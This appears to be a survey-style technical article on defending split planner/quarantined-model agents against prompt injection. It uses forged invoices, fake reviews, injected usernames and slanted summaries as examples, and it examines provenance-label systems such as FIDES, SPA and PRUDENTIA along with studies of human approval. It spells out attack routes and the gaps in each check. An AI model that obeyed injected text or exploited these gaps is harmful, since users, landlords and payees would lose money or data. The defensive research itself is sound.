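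In one case, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called dotfiles. The project names are hidden from the planner, so it checks each project in order with the question "Is this project name dotfiles?" and acts on the first yes. An attacker who has placed a project above the real dotfiles in the list needs only a yes for that project. The agent then invites Marko to the attacker's project and never checks the real one.

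In the other case, the user wants to add stefan01 to a project as a developer. The planner types "stefan" into the search box and has the quarantined model check each result. An attacker could register a username such as stefan_i_am_the_right_person, which would appear in the same search and also serve as a prompt injection. If the quarantined model returns yes for that name, the attacker gets developer access to the project.

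Nikolić and colleagues note that this attack is difficult because the attacker must guess the user's task, predict the search term and fit a working injection into a username. They did not show that such a username would deceive a real quarantined model. The examples show what happens if the model gives a false yes, but not how often it would.

The conditions are easier to meet in a mailbox. Suppose the planner goes through ten emails, newest first, and stops at the first one the quarantined model classifies as an invoice from Novak Plumbing. A forger only has to send a convincing invoice after the real one. The planner reaches the forged email first, and the quarantined model accepts it even without a prompt injection.

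Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all candidates in parallel and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering. This would expose the false dotfiles project, because the real one would also get a yes. Each candidate goes to the quarantined model in a separate call, so the attacker cannot turn the real project's yes into a no. The check fails if the real item is missing from the list, for instance because it is on the next page of results. It can also stop a legitimate task, since Novak may well have sent two genuine invoices.

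When the user gives an exact name such as "stefan01", ordinary code can do the comparison, just as it can read an email's sender field. A model is needed only when the user describes the item loosely, as in "the project with my shell settings".

Separate calls help less when the agent ranks the candidates. Suppose eight plumbers send quotes and the quarantined model scores each quote from 0 to 10 in its own call. A dishonest plumber cannot lower the other seven scores, but may be able to raise their own through what they write in their quote. A 10 would guarantee them at least a tie for first place.

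### Averages, medians and fake reviews

Ratings are harder to corrupt when many people contribute to each one. Nikolić and colleagues use the term "aggregate manipulation" for an attacker's attempt to change a combined result, such as the overall opinion in a set of reviews. They argue that scoring each review in a separate call limits the attack, because an instruction hidden in one review can affect only that review's score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend separate calls for files.

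Suppose a product has 20 honest reviews that each score 3 out of 10, and the attacker adds fake reviews that each score 10. With $f$ fakes, the mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 3 + 10f}{20 + f}.$$

The median is the middle score once the reviews are in order, or halfway between the two middle scores if their number is even.

| Fake reviews | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3 |
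| 8 | 5.00 | 3 |
| 19 | 6.41 | 3 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 6.5 |
| 21 | 6.59 | 10 |

The median stays at 3 until there are as many fake reviews as honest ones, and one more fake raises it to 10. Each fake raises the mean slightly, so an attacker with only a few fakes has some influence, but the mean never reaches 10 while any honest reviews remain. To get a product bought by an agent that buys anything scoring above 4.9, an attacker would need eight fakes if the agent used the mean and 20 if it used the median.

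The limit of 10 also restricts how far a fake review can move the mean. If the quarantined model could return any integer, one fake review with a score of 10,000 would raise the mean to about 479 but leave the median at 3.

Now suppose the planner puts all 21 reviews into one call and requests an overall score from 0 to 10. The quarantined model processes the fake review together with the honest ones, and the fake one can include an instruction to ignore the rest. Under the worst-case assumption, the attacker controls the whole answer, so one review is enough to produce a 10. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a review instructs the model to report every review of the product as positive and every review of its competitors as negative.

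The single score carries about 3.5 bits, while 21 separate scores carry about 73. Only the separate scores limit the attacker, despite their larger total capacity, because that capacity is divided among 21 authors and the attacker wrote only one of the reviews.

This protection depends on how hard it is for one person to post as many authors. If a site accepts reviews from anyone with an email address, 21 fake reviews may cost very little. The attacker doesn't need an injection, because the quarantined model will correctly label each review as enthusiastic. If only verified buyers can post reviews, each fake costs the price of the product, unless the seller is buying from itself.

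Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent uses medians, so one false score has little effect on a product with many reviews. But it takes the medians of the support and relevance scores separately, so a review that the quarantined model marks as irrelevant still counts in full towards support. Dropping such reviews before taking the median would remove some clumsy fakes, but an attacker who controls the answers could mark each fake as relevant.

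The number of honest reviews also matters, which is why Jacob and colleagues report the count to the planner. If a new product has three honest reviews, four fakes are enough to move its median to 10. A seller who wants to win a comparison can relist the product under a new name, where it has no honest reviews and a single fake sets both the mean and the median.

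## Summaries and extracted text that a planner or a person relies on

The user asked for a description of Novak's work, which typed answers can't provide. The invoice program therefore has the quarantined model write two sentences about the email and stores them in the variable `work`. Ordinary software can't check free text against a list or a range, so under the worst-case assumption the email's author chooses every word. The possible harm depends on who reads the text.

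```python
ask_planner("What should happen next?", work)   # the planner reads it
send_email(to=landlord, body=work)              # another person reads it
show_to_user(work)                              # the user reads it
```

The original program contains only the last line.

### One description, three readers

Suppose the user also asks the agent to do anything Novak says needs doing next, and the designer lets the planner read the description. A forger can make the quarantined model report that Novak serviced the boiler and that the warranty requires the user to send their last three bank statements to a given address. The planner chooses its next step with that text in its context, and may send the statements. An outsider can therefore add an action, which breaks control-flow integrity. Summarising does not filter out the attack, because the attack can also steer the model that writes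 the summary.

Keeping the text short reduces the risk but does not remove it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a coding agent that learns about outside software only through a strictly formatted description, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether even that was safe, and suggested the 29-character name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which refers to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation. He did not show that a planner would act on it.

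Keeping the text in a variable protects the planner but may not protect the recipient, as with the web page summary emailed to the boss. For example, a user who rents the flat might want the description sent to the landlord, who reimburses repairs. The forger can write that the landlord should reimburse Novak directly, at an account given in the text. A landlord who does so loses money without ever having used the agent.

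The text can also reach a planner later. The landlord may have an agent that trusts email from tenants, or the user's own agent may save the description in a household log that it reads next month. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore want the output of a model that has read untrusted input to carry no downstream risks, such as embedded links that leak data or text that manipulates an agent's later behaviour.

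When the program shows the description to the user, the user, rather than the program, may act on it. A forger might make it say that Novak has serviced the boiler and changed banks, and that the user should update Novak's details before the next bill. If the user does so, they add the forger's account number to their saved payees. The next payment to Novak then goes to the forger, even if the plan correctly takes the account number from the user's own records.

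### Bias without an instruction

The quarantined model can summarize a document accurately and still pass on a false claim from it, such as a pump replacement that never took place, just as it can correctly extract a forged account number.

A summary can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose the third page of the invoice says that paying it starts a service contract at 39 euros a month. The user asked for two sentences about the work, so the model leaves the contract out. The email might also mislead through emphasis, describing at length how the technician made a dangerous leak safe and mentioning in half a line that he fitted a part nobody had ordered. Somebody could also publish the same praise on ten pages to influence an agent that checks several sources when the user asks whether Novak is reliable.

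Models distort emphasis and leave out the limits of conclusions even when nobody is trying to make them do so. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared source texts with model-written versions and found that the sentiment had shifted in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94%, the summary gave too much weight to the beginning of the text, so a supplier might get a more favorable summary by putting flattering claims first. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared scientific abstracts with 4,300 summaries written by language models. The odds that a conclusion was stated generally, rather than restricted to what the researchers had studied, were about twice as high in the summaries.

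### Experiments with planted claims

Several experiments add false or slanted claims, but no commands, to what a model reads. They mostly measure the model's answer or verdict, not the wording of a summary, and none used a split agent. They are still informative about the quarantined model because it has to read the same kind of material.

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to judge claims from a fact-checking dataset using ten retrieved passages, then replaced one, three or five of the passages with false material. The agents ran on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without false passages, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, excluding cases where the agent declined to give a verdict. The first false passage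 caused most of the increase in errors, whereas one fake review barely changes the median when reviews are scored separately.

With one false passage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong in 29.3% of its verdicts and Qwen2.5-72B in 71.1%. The style of the passage also made a difference. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the agents in 54.8% of cases, compared with 42.4% for formal prose with citations and 36.9% for rumour.

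Zhan and colleagues also tested pairs of claims that differed only in how confident the wording was. The models misjudged 14.5% of true claims hedged with phrases such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8% of the confident versions. Hedging a false claim did not make it much easier to detect. A model could therefore favor a careless technician's confident report over one from a careful technician who writes that a valve "may" need replacing.

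*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested how a single false article in search results affects an agent's answers. Shah and Ozgur generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and asked questions that a model could answer only by searching. In the attacked condition, a detailed but false article appeared at the top of the first page of results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could run as many searches as it was likely to need and true articles contradicting the false one were available. Shah and Ozgur report similar drops for o3, o1 and GPT-4o. They also found that the agents seldom searched further when sources conflicted and remained highly confident when wrong.

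The test used invented worlds so that the models could not answer from memory, but this also meant they could not use background knowledge to spot false information. The test is therefore harder than one about well-known facts. It still matches the Novak case fairly well, because no model has prior knowledge of what happened to the user's boiler. Newer models may be better at noticing conflicts between sources, but the invoice program gives the quarantined model only one source.

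*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting statements attributed to different kinds of source, such as governments and newspapers. The models had a consistent order of preference, but repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse it. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Like other defences that rely on training, fine-tuning offers no guarantee.

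Someone who wants an AI to choose them can also automate the wording of their text. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite a short search snippet so that the AI writing a search overview is more likely to choose it. The rewriting model has access to all the competing snippets. A plumber could use a similar tool to reword a quote.

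### Experiments where the source contains instructions

Tests with hidden commands measure whether a model obeys a command, and it may obey one that it would never have inferred from the facts. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people as they carried out realistic tasks with an agent that had already been compromised. In one of nine scenarios, a participant chose a job candidate with help from an agent that had read a hidden note in a résumé that biased its advice.

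Only 8.6% of all participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had said they were confident in their ability to perceive AI risks. Technical experts were often more susceptible, which Li and colleagues attribute to the experts' trust in the agent's process. Four of the nine scenarios corrupted the agent's memory or tools instead of its reading material, so the 8.6% measures how often people notice a compromised agent in general, not a slanted summary in particular. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that the user will catch what the quarantined model let through.

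### A user who approves text for the planner

Some designs nevertheless make the user the last check. Untrusted Content Masking does this for tasks that the planner can't complete using typed answers, such as "What new feature is this issue requesting?" When the planner declares a task unsolvable, the software offers it a quarantined model that may return free text. The user sees the extracted text, which enters the planner's context only if they approve it.

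Nikolić and colleagues say that this fallback preserves security if the user, who knows the task and which element the planner asked about, won't approve malicious content. They measured how many tasks the agent completed with the fallback, but did not test whether people would refuse malicious text.

The user may also check whether the extracted text is accurate without considering how the planner will react to it. Suppose the issue requests an export button and says that the reporter needs developer access to test it. The quarantined model correctly extracts both statements. When asked about the extracted answer, the user sees that it matches the issue and approves it. The user needed to predict how the planner would react to the sentence about access, and few people could do that reliably.

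Nikolić and colleagues mention an alternative they did not implement. The planner could see the hidden element but enter an "untrusted mode" in which the software forbids certain actions, such as leaving the page. The user would need to approve only tasks that can't be finished under those limits. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) goes further and presents a design in which the user is never asked to approve a value.

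### How often people catch a bad request

In direct tests of approval prompts, people catch few dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

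Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose. Data from real use is consistent with the figures, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans it proposes, perhaps because a plan is easier to disagree with than a command.

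Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the reviewer sees. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

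| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version shows, for instance, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

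Some of the unsafe requests were visibly wrong on their own, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Reviewers with the full log approved 10 of 40 of these, and reviewers with the rearranged facts approved 7 of 40, although both groups had the user's restriction on the screen. Real users would probably do worse, because these volunteers knew they were there to judge requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they were for Anthropic's testers.

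People also approve actions that they can see nobody asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's tasks, and every prompt stated in plain language the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 participants who decided on actions one at a time approved these seven 40.3% of the time. They were most likely to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight (88.2%) and least likely to approve a public post saying that the user was travelling (20.6%). No attacker was controlling the agent, and some participants may have welcomed the call. An attacker can exploit that attitude by making an extra request look helpful.

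Asking people less often did not make them more careful. Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. These participants approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that the software still asked them about. The comparison is imperfect, since they saw only the kinds of action for which they had chosen "ask", but it counts against fatigue as the only explanation.

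Evidence from everyday work is observational. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that, among people reviewing code written by AI agents, approval rose while line-by-line comments fell by 28%. Some of this change may reflect earned trust, but reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

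### Exact values in place of a description

One reply to these results is that in most prompts, users are asked the wrong question. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a user who sees only "Allow this action?" is essentially guessing. A description written by the agent may be worse, because a compromised agent can describe a harmful call as harmless.

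In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) use software outside the agent's reach to generate the approval card from the actual tool call. In their example, the user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. The agent's own description leaves out the blind copy, but the card shows both recipients and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The researchers gave each version to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

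Across Kodathala and colleagues' attacks, the card raised the models' detection rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. When a simulated approver compared the card with the task, the success rate of attacks with a false description fell from 54% to 3%. The study has no data on people, but its simulation shows that the card contains the information an attentive approver needs. When Hossain and colleagues showed volunteers the exact arguments, unsafe approvals fell much less, from 55.0% to 43.3%.

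A card also helps only if the approved call is the one that runs. European payment rules already require this for online payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the authentication code. But of the ten agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited, they could test this in eight, and in four of those the action could still change after approval. Even with their own system, an agent that flooded a simulated human approver with repeated requests still obtained approval in 45% to 60% of cases.

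For the Novak payment, a card generated from the call would truthfully show 480 euros and the forger's account number. The user would learn little from it, since hardly anyone knows their plumber's account number by heart. The number is exact, but it comes from the forged email. The card becomes useful when it also shows a value from a trusted source:

| | In this invoice | In your saved payees |
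|---|---|---|
| Payee | Novak Plumbing | Novak Plumbing |
| Account ending in | 9026 | 4471 |

The revised invoice program already makes this comparison in ordinary code, so it can detect the mismatch without the user. The user still needs to find out whether Novak has really changed banks, by calling a number they had before the email arrived.

A more elaborate card can introduce new errors. Hossain and colleagues' statements about consequences depend on a monitor that tracks how the agent produced each file. Out of 120 violations, the monitor missed seven and could not reach a verdict on six. Reviewers never see the missed violations, and a confident statement may discourage them from checking further. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it, and propose testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong statements.

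The program usually has no trusted record to compare with the description of Novak's work. The user might have a booking that says "annual service", which would expose an invented pump replacement, but most details exist only in the email. The program can at least label the text as the supplier's account and show the original invoice next to it. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent, and they recommend warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to verify. Opening the invoice at the page with the monthly contract would meet both criteria, provided something had flagged that page.

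## Tracking where values came from and blocking them at the tool call

A card can show the invoice's account number next to the saved one only if software has recorded where each number came from. Software can also use that record to stop a payment without involving the user. It attaches a provenance label to every value, showing which sources could have influenced it, and checks these labels before each tool call. FIDES, the step-by-step agent that Costa and colleagues built, works this way.

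### Two labels and how they combine

Each value in FIDES has an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). A value made from several others gets the more restrictive label of each kind. With the symbol $\sqcup$ for combining labels,

$$T \sqcup U = U, \qquad L \sqcup H = H.$$

Adding a trusted delivery fee to an untrusted price therefore gives an untrusted total.

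A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read a value. Suppose the user and Novak may read the invoice, and the user and the landlord may read the lease. Then only the user may read a summary of both, because only the user is on both lists. Integrity labels can similarly list possible authors, but those lists merge, so the summary's possible authors would include both Novak and the landlord.

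Nobody can say exactly which parts of a prompt shaped a model's answer. FIDES therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt, so a summary of an untrusted email is always labeled untrusted, even if it is accurate. A tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

In an ordinary agent loop, this rule would make every call untrusted once the email entered the conversation, even calls unrelated to the email. FIDES prevents this with its hidden variables. It hides a result field by field, so the planner might see a trusted timestamp next to variable names that stand for the subject and the body. Each hidden value keeps its own label, so the decision to make a call can have a different label from its arguments.

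### The check before each call

Before running a call, FIDES compares its labels with a policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trusted-action policy is for calls with consequences, such as payments. If the decision to call the tool has the integrity label $\ell_f$ and the $n$ arguments have the labels $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$, the call may run only if

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = T.$$

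A single untrusted argument is enough to block the call.

The permitted-flow policy allows a call that sends data to someone only if every recipient already has permission to read that data. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, since an attacker could still cause an email to go out, but it limits what the email can disclose. An injected request to send the user's bank statements to a stranger would fail even if the attacker had taken over the planner.

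With the trusted-action policy alone, the agent could send a secret to someone not on the secret's list of readers, as long as only trusted data had influenced the call. This is reasonable if the user asks the agent to send a bank statement to a new accountant, but applying both policies would block that email.

The trusted-action policy would block the user's request to email the web page summary to their boss. Because FIDES labels arguments separately, a designer can write a finer rule for a messaging tool. The recipient and the decision to send must be trusted, but the content of the message may be untrusted.

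### The invoice program under these rules

For the Novak request, the planner fetches the email and gets a variable name instead of the body. It uses the quarantined model to extract the account number and the amount, and both go into untrusted variables. The conversation is still trusted at this point. But the planner has to determine whether the amount is under 500 euros, and it makes the conversation untrusted when it opens the amount. The decision to pay, the account and the amount are then all untrusted, so the check blocks the payment. The user still gets the description of the work, because FIDES applies no policy to replies.

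The check would also block a genuine invoice. The outcome changes only if the user asks for something else or the designer checks fewer labels.

| User's request | Decision | Account | Amount | Check all three | Check decision and account | Check decision only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the latest invoice if it is under 500 euros | U | U | U | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Pay the latest invoice | T | U | U | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
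| Pay the latest invoice to the saved account | T | T | U | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Pay 450 euros to the saved account | T | T | T | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The finer rule checks the decision and the account, so the forger can't collect any money. But it lets the email set any amount, because the 500-euro test was the step that made the conversation untrusted.

In their experiments, Costa and colleagues applied the weakest of these checks to payments. It ignores the labels of the arguments, so a user who asked the agent to pay Novak's latest invoice would have no protection against a forged account number.

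### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with an attacker who knows the agent's tools and writes instructions for using them. They compared it with an ordinary agent loop, a planner that can pass variables along but can't read their contents, and Tool Filter, in which a model starts by removing the tools the task doesn't need. The table shows the number of successful attacks with GPT-4o, excluding cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged.

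| Planner | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 152 | 0 |
| Tool Filter | 20 | Not tested |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |

No attack succeeded against any planner when the checks were on. Without them, FIDES could open an untrusted variable and follow instructions it found there. In Costa and colleagues' results, the planner that never opens a variable was not open to attack even without the checks, although they state that every planner was. That planner also completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary loop.

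Some of the removed cases were attempts the checks had already blocked. In others, the attacker got the agent to recommend a particular place to the user. Costa and colleagues left these out because the agent's actions didn't change, so the zeros don't cover misleading text.

The labels also favoured the defence. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack put text there. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not that someone setting up a real mailbox would label the fields correctly. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The planner couldn't see the transaction descriptions, but it could see the amounts, which were labelled as trusted. It judged a large one to be suspicious and changed the password. No rule blocked this, even though anyone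 who sends a transfer chooses its amount.

The checks reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. Both models in the table date from 2024.

| Tasks completed | Ordinary loop, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | Ordinary loop, o1 | FIDES with checks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
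| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

The stronger model closed much of the gap in office and travel tasks, where GPT-4o had often confused the variables. It helped less in banking and chat. Costa and colleagues classify only about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the chat tasks as data independent, and FIDES with o1 was already close to those figures. A better model can't help much with the rest, because completing them properly requires acting on untrusted data, which the policies forbid.

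### Explicit secrecy and what it leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that their checks can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible states of the stored data that differ only in secrets, written $d_1 =_L d_2$. Let $g$ be the effect of one particular sequence of steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that whenever the agent takes that sequence from $d_1$,

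$$g(d_1) =_L g(d_2) \quad \text{for every } d_2 \text{ with } d_1 =_L d_2.$$

The definition requires that if the same steps were replayed with different secrets, an outsider would observe no difference. It does not cover whether the agent would have taken the same steps with those secrets.

Suppose a plumber quotes 3,000 euros for a new boiler, and the user asks the agent to accept if the bank balance covers it. If it does, the agent sends a fixed message, "Please go ahead." The text of the message doesn't depend on the balance, so explicit secrecy holds. But the plumber still learns, through an implicit flow, that the user has at least 3,000 euros.

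Non-interference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues say enforcing it would essentially mean banning every publicly visible call once the agent has read anything secret. Their definition also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes several ways an observer can exploit such gaps. If a program requests the same harmless web page a secret number of times, the site's owner can read the number from the access log. If the number lies between 0 and 1,023, a single run reveals all $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit per run, so an attacker who can vary the condition could find the same number in ten runs. The time a step takes can also depend on a secret.

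Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest limiting such loops, merging repeated requests into one, handling errors like ordinary results and making each step take a fixed amount of time. They don't report any tests of these measures, and none would help with the boiler, because the plumber has to receive an answer.

Refusing to act can reveal information too. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), an outsider asked an agent to clean up a list that mixed real private records with invented ones. The agent refused to delete the real records, which showed the outsider which records were real.

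### A trusted payment that an email triggers

Implicit flows affect integrity in a similar way. Suppose the user and Novak have agreed on 450 euros for a repair, and the user asks the agent to pay once Novak reports that the work is finished. A planner that writes its whole program in advance might produce this:

```python
finished = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does the email say that the repair is finished?",
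    email,
    answer_form=yes_or_no                        # untrusted
)

if finished:
    pay(
        account=get_saved_payee("Novak Plumbing").account,   # trusted
        amount=450                                           # trusted
    )
```

The account comes from the user's records and the amount from the request, so both arguments to `pay` have trusted labels. A check that covers only the arguments allows the payment, even though whether it happened depended on the email. Novak, or anyone writing in Novak's name, can get the 450 euros paid before the repair is done.

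FIDES handles this case better because its planner makes the decision during the task. Once the planner reads the answer, both the conversation and the decision to pay become untrusted. The trusted-action policy then blocks the payment, unless the designer made an exception for yes-or-no answers. When the program is written in advance, ordinary code evaluates the condition and the planner never sees the answer.

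A planner can base a decision on untrusted data without opening any of it. Costa and colleagues show a run of the variables-only planner, which hides data in the same way as FIDES. The user asks the agent to add Alice to the chat channel with the fewest messages. The planner cannot read the messages, but it can count them, so it picks the right channel while its context stays trusted throughout. Anyone who can post messages can therefore influence which channel Alice is added to.

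### Labelling the conditions as well

The standard way to label a program's conditions is with a program-counter label, which records what influenced whether the current step runs. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies this method to an agent that writes its complete plan before calling any tool.

The program-counter label, $pc$, starts with the label of the user's request. When the plan reaches a condition $c$, both branches get the label

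$$pc' = pc \sqcup \lambda(c),$$

where $\lambda(c)$ is the combined label of the values in the condition. SPA adds this label to those of the arguments when it checks a call. In the repair program, the request is trusted and `finished` is untrusted, so $pc' = T \sqcup U = U$. The payment requires trusted inputs, so SPA rejects the plan. Loops work the same way. If an email contains the list of bills to pay, everything inside the loop inherits the email's label.

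SPA checks the whole plan before any step runs. Which branch the data will select isn't known yet, so SPA has to check both, and it rejects a plan for a single forbidden call even if the agent would never have reached that call. Girrens and Wang don't let the planner try again after a rejection, so that it can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes.

Labelling conditions closes the gap in the repair program, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the user asked. The same happens in any task where outside data has to decide whether the agent takes a consequential action. The original Novak request would fail even with a saved account, and so would a request to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. Conditions that choose between harmless steps can stay. For example, an agent may check a second weather site if the first is down, provided the tool's policy accepts untrusted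 input.

With a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks with its label checks off and 29.0% with them on. The checks rejected about 53% of all runs. Conditions account for only some of these rejections. SPA sets one trust requirement for a whole tool, so if the email tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects an untrusted message as well as an untrusted recipient. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work, which would let SPA express the rule for messages that FIDES already can.

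### Labels that last until the next request

An agent also has to keep the labels on information it stores. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. An attacker has put a false account number and a hidden instruction in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent puts its saved notes into the planner's prompt, the planner reads the hidden instruction. If the agent keeps the account number but loses its label, the payment goes to the attacker.

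SPA stores each result in three parts:

- the value itself, such as the account number;
- its label;
- a description of the result, which the planner wrote from trusted input before the result existed.

On Tuesday, the planner receives only the description, which shows that Monday's work produced an invoice with an account number. The planner can then write a step that retrieves the number. When the plan runs, the forged number still has its original untrusted label, so the check rejects the payment.

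To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. They also tried a version that had no checks and showed the stored values to later planners.

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, checks off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, checks on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
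| Linked requests, checks off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests, checks on | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Linked requests, checks off, stored values visible | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The experiment measures the labels' drawbacks better than their benefits. Attacks almost never succeeded even with the checks off, because the planner wrote its plan before any injected text arrived. Showing the planner the stored values made little difference, but Girrens and Wang say this attack is a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory. Two of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful with the checks on were in runs where SPA had rejected the plan.

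Although the stored values were hidden, SPA could usually find them. When a later request needed something that an earlier one had stored, SPA retrieved it 95.4% of the time with the checks off and 89.9% with them on.

The label stays on a value even if the user has good reason to trust it. Suppose the user phones Novak on Monday evening and confirms the account number. SPA has no way to record this, so it would still reject Tuesday's payment. The user would have to type the account number and the amount into the request, where they count as trusted.

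### How often the user has to step in

An agent can also ask the user when a call fails the check. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this changes how to judge systems like FIDES. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that got no help from the user with an unprotected one that could act freely. In practice, many agents ask for approval before every consequential action. Labels can reduce the number of questions, because the agent needs approval only for calls that the policy doesn't already allow.

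Kolluri and colleagues therefore count interventions. If $v_i$ is the number of calls in task $i$ that fail the check, and $n$ is the number of tasks, the completion rate with at most $k$ interventions per task is

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\,i : \text{the agent completes task } i \text{ and } v_i \le k\,\}\big|.$$

Setting $k$ to 0 gives the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anything. Another metric is the total number of interventions across completed tasks.

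Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is a version of FIDES whose planner is given the policies and labels. Without them, a planner may open an untrusted variable unnecessarily, which can cause the check to block its next calls. PRUDENTIA's planner is told to explain why it needs to open a variable and which calls it intends to make afterwards.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of asking about each call that depends on it. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. If the planner only needs the text for its reply and no consequential calls will follow, it can open the variable without asking the user.

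The table gives the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, the newest model in the study. All figures are averages over several runs.

| Agent | Completed with no intervention | Completed with any number | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, asks about every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary loop with labels and checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
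| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

FIDES does better on this measure than the ordinary loop, which could finish only about a third of the tasks without asking. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, FIDES needed roughly one intervention for every two tasks it completed, and PRUDENTIA needed one for every eleven.

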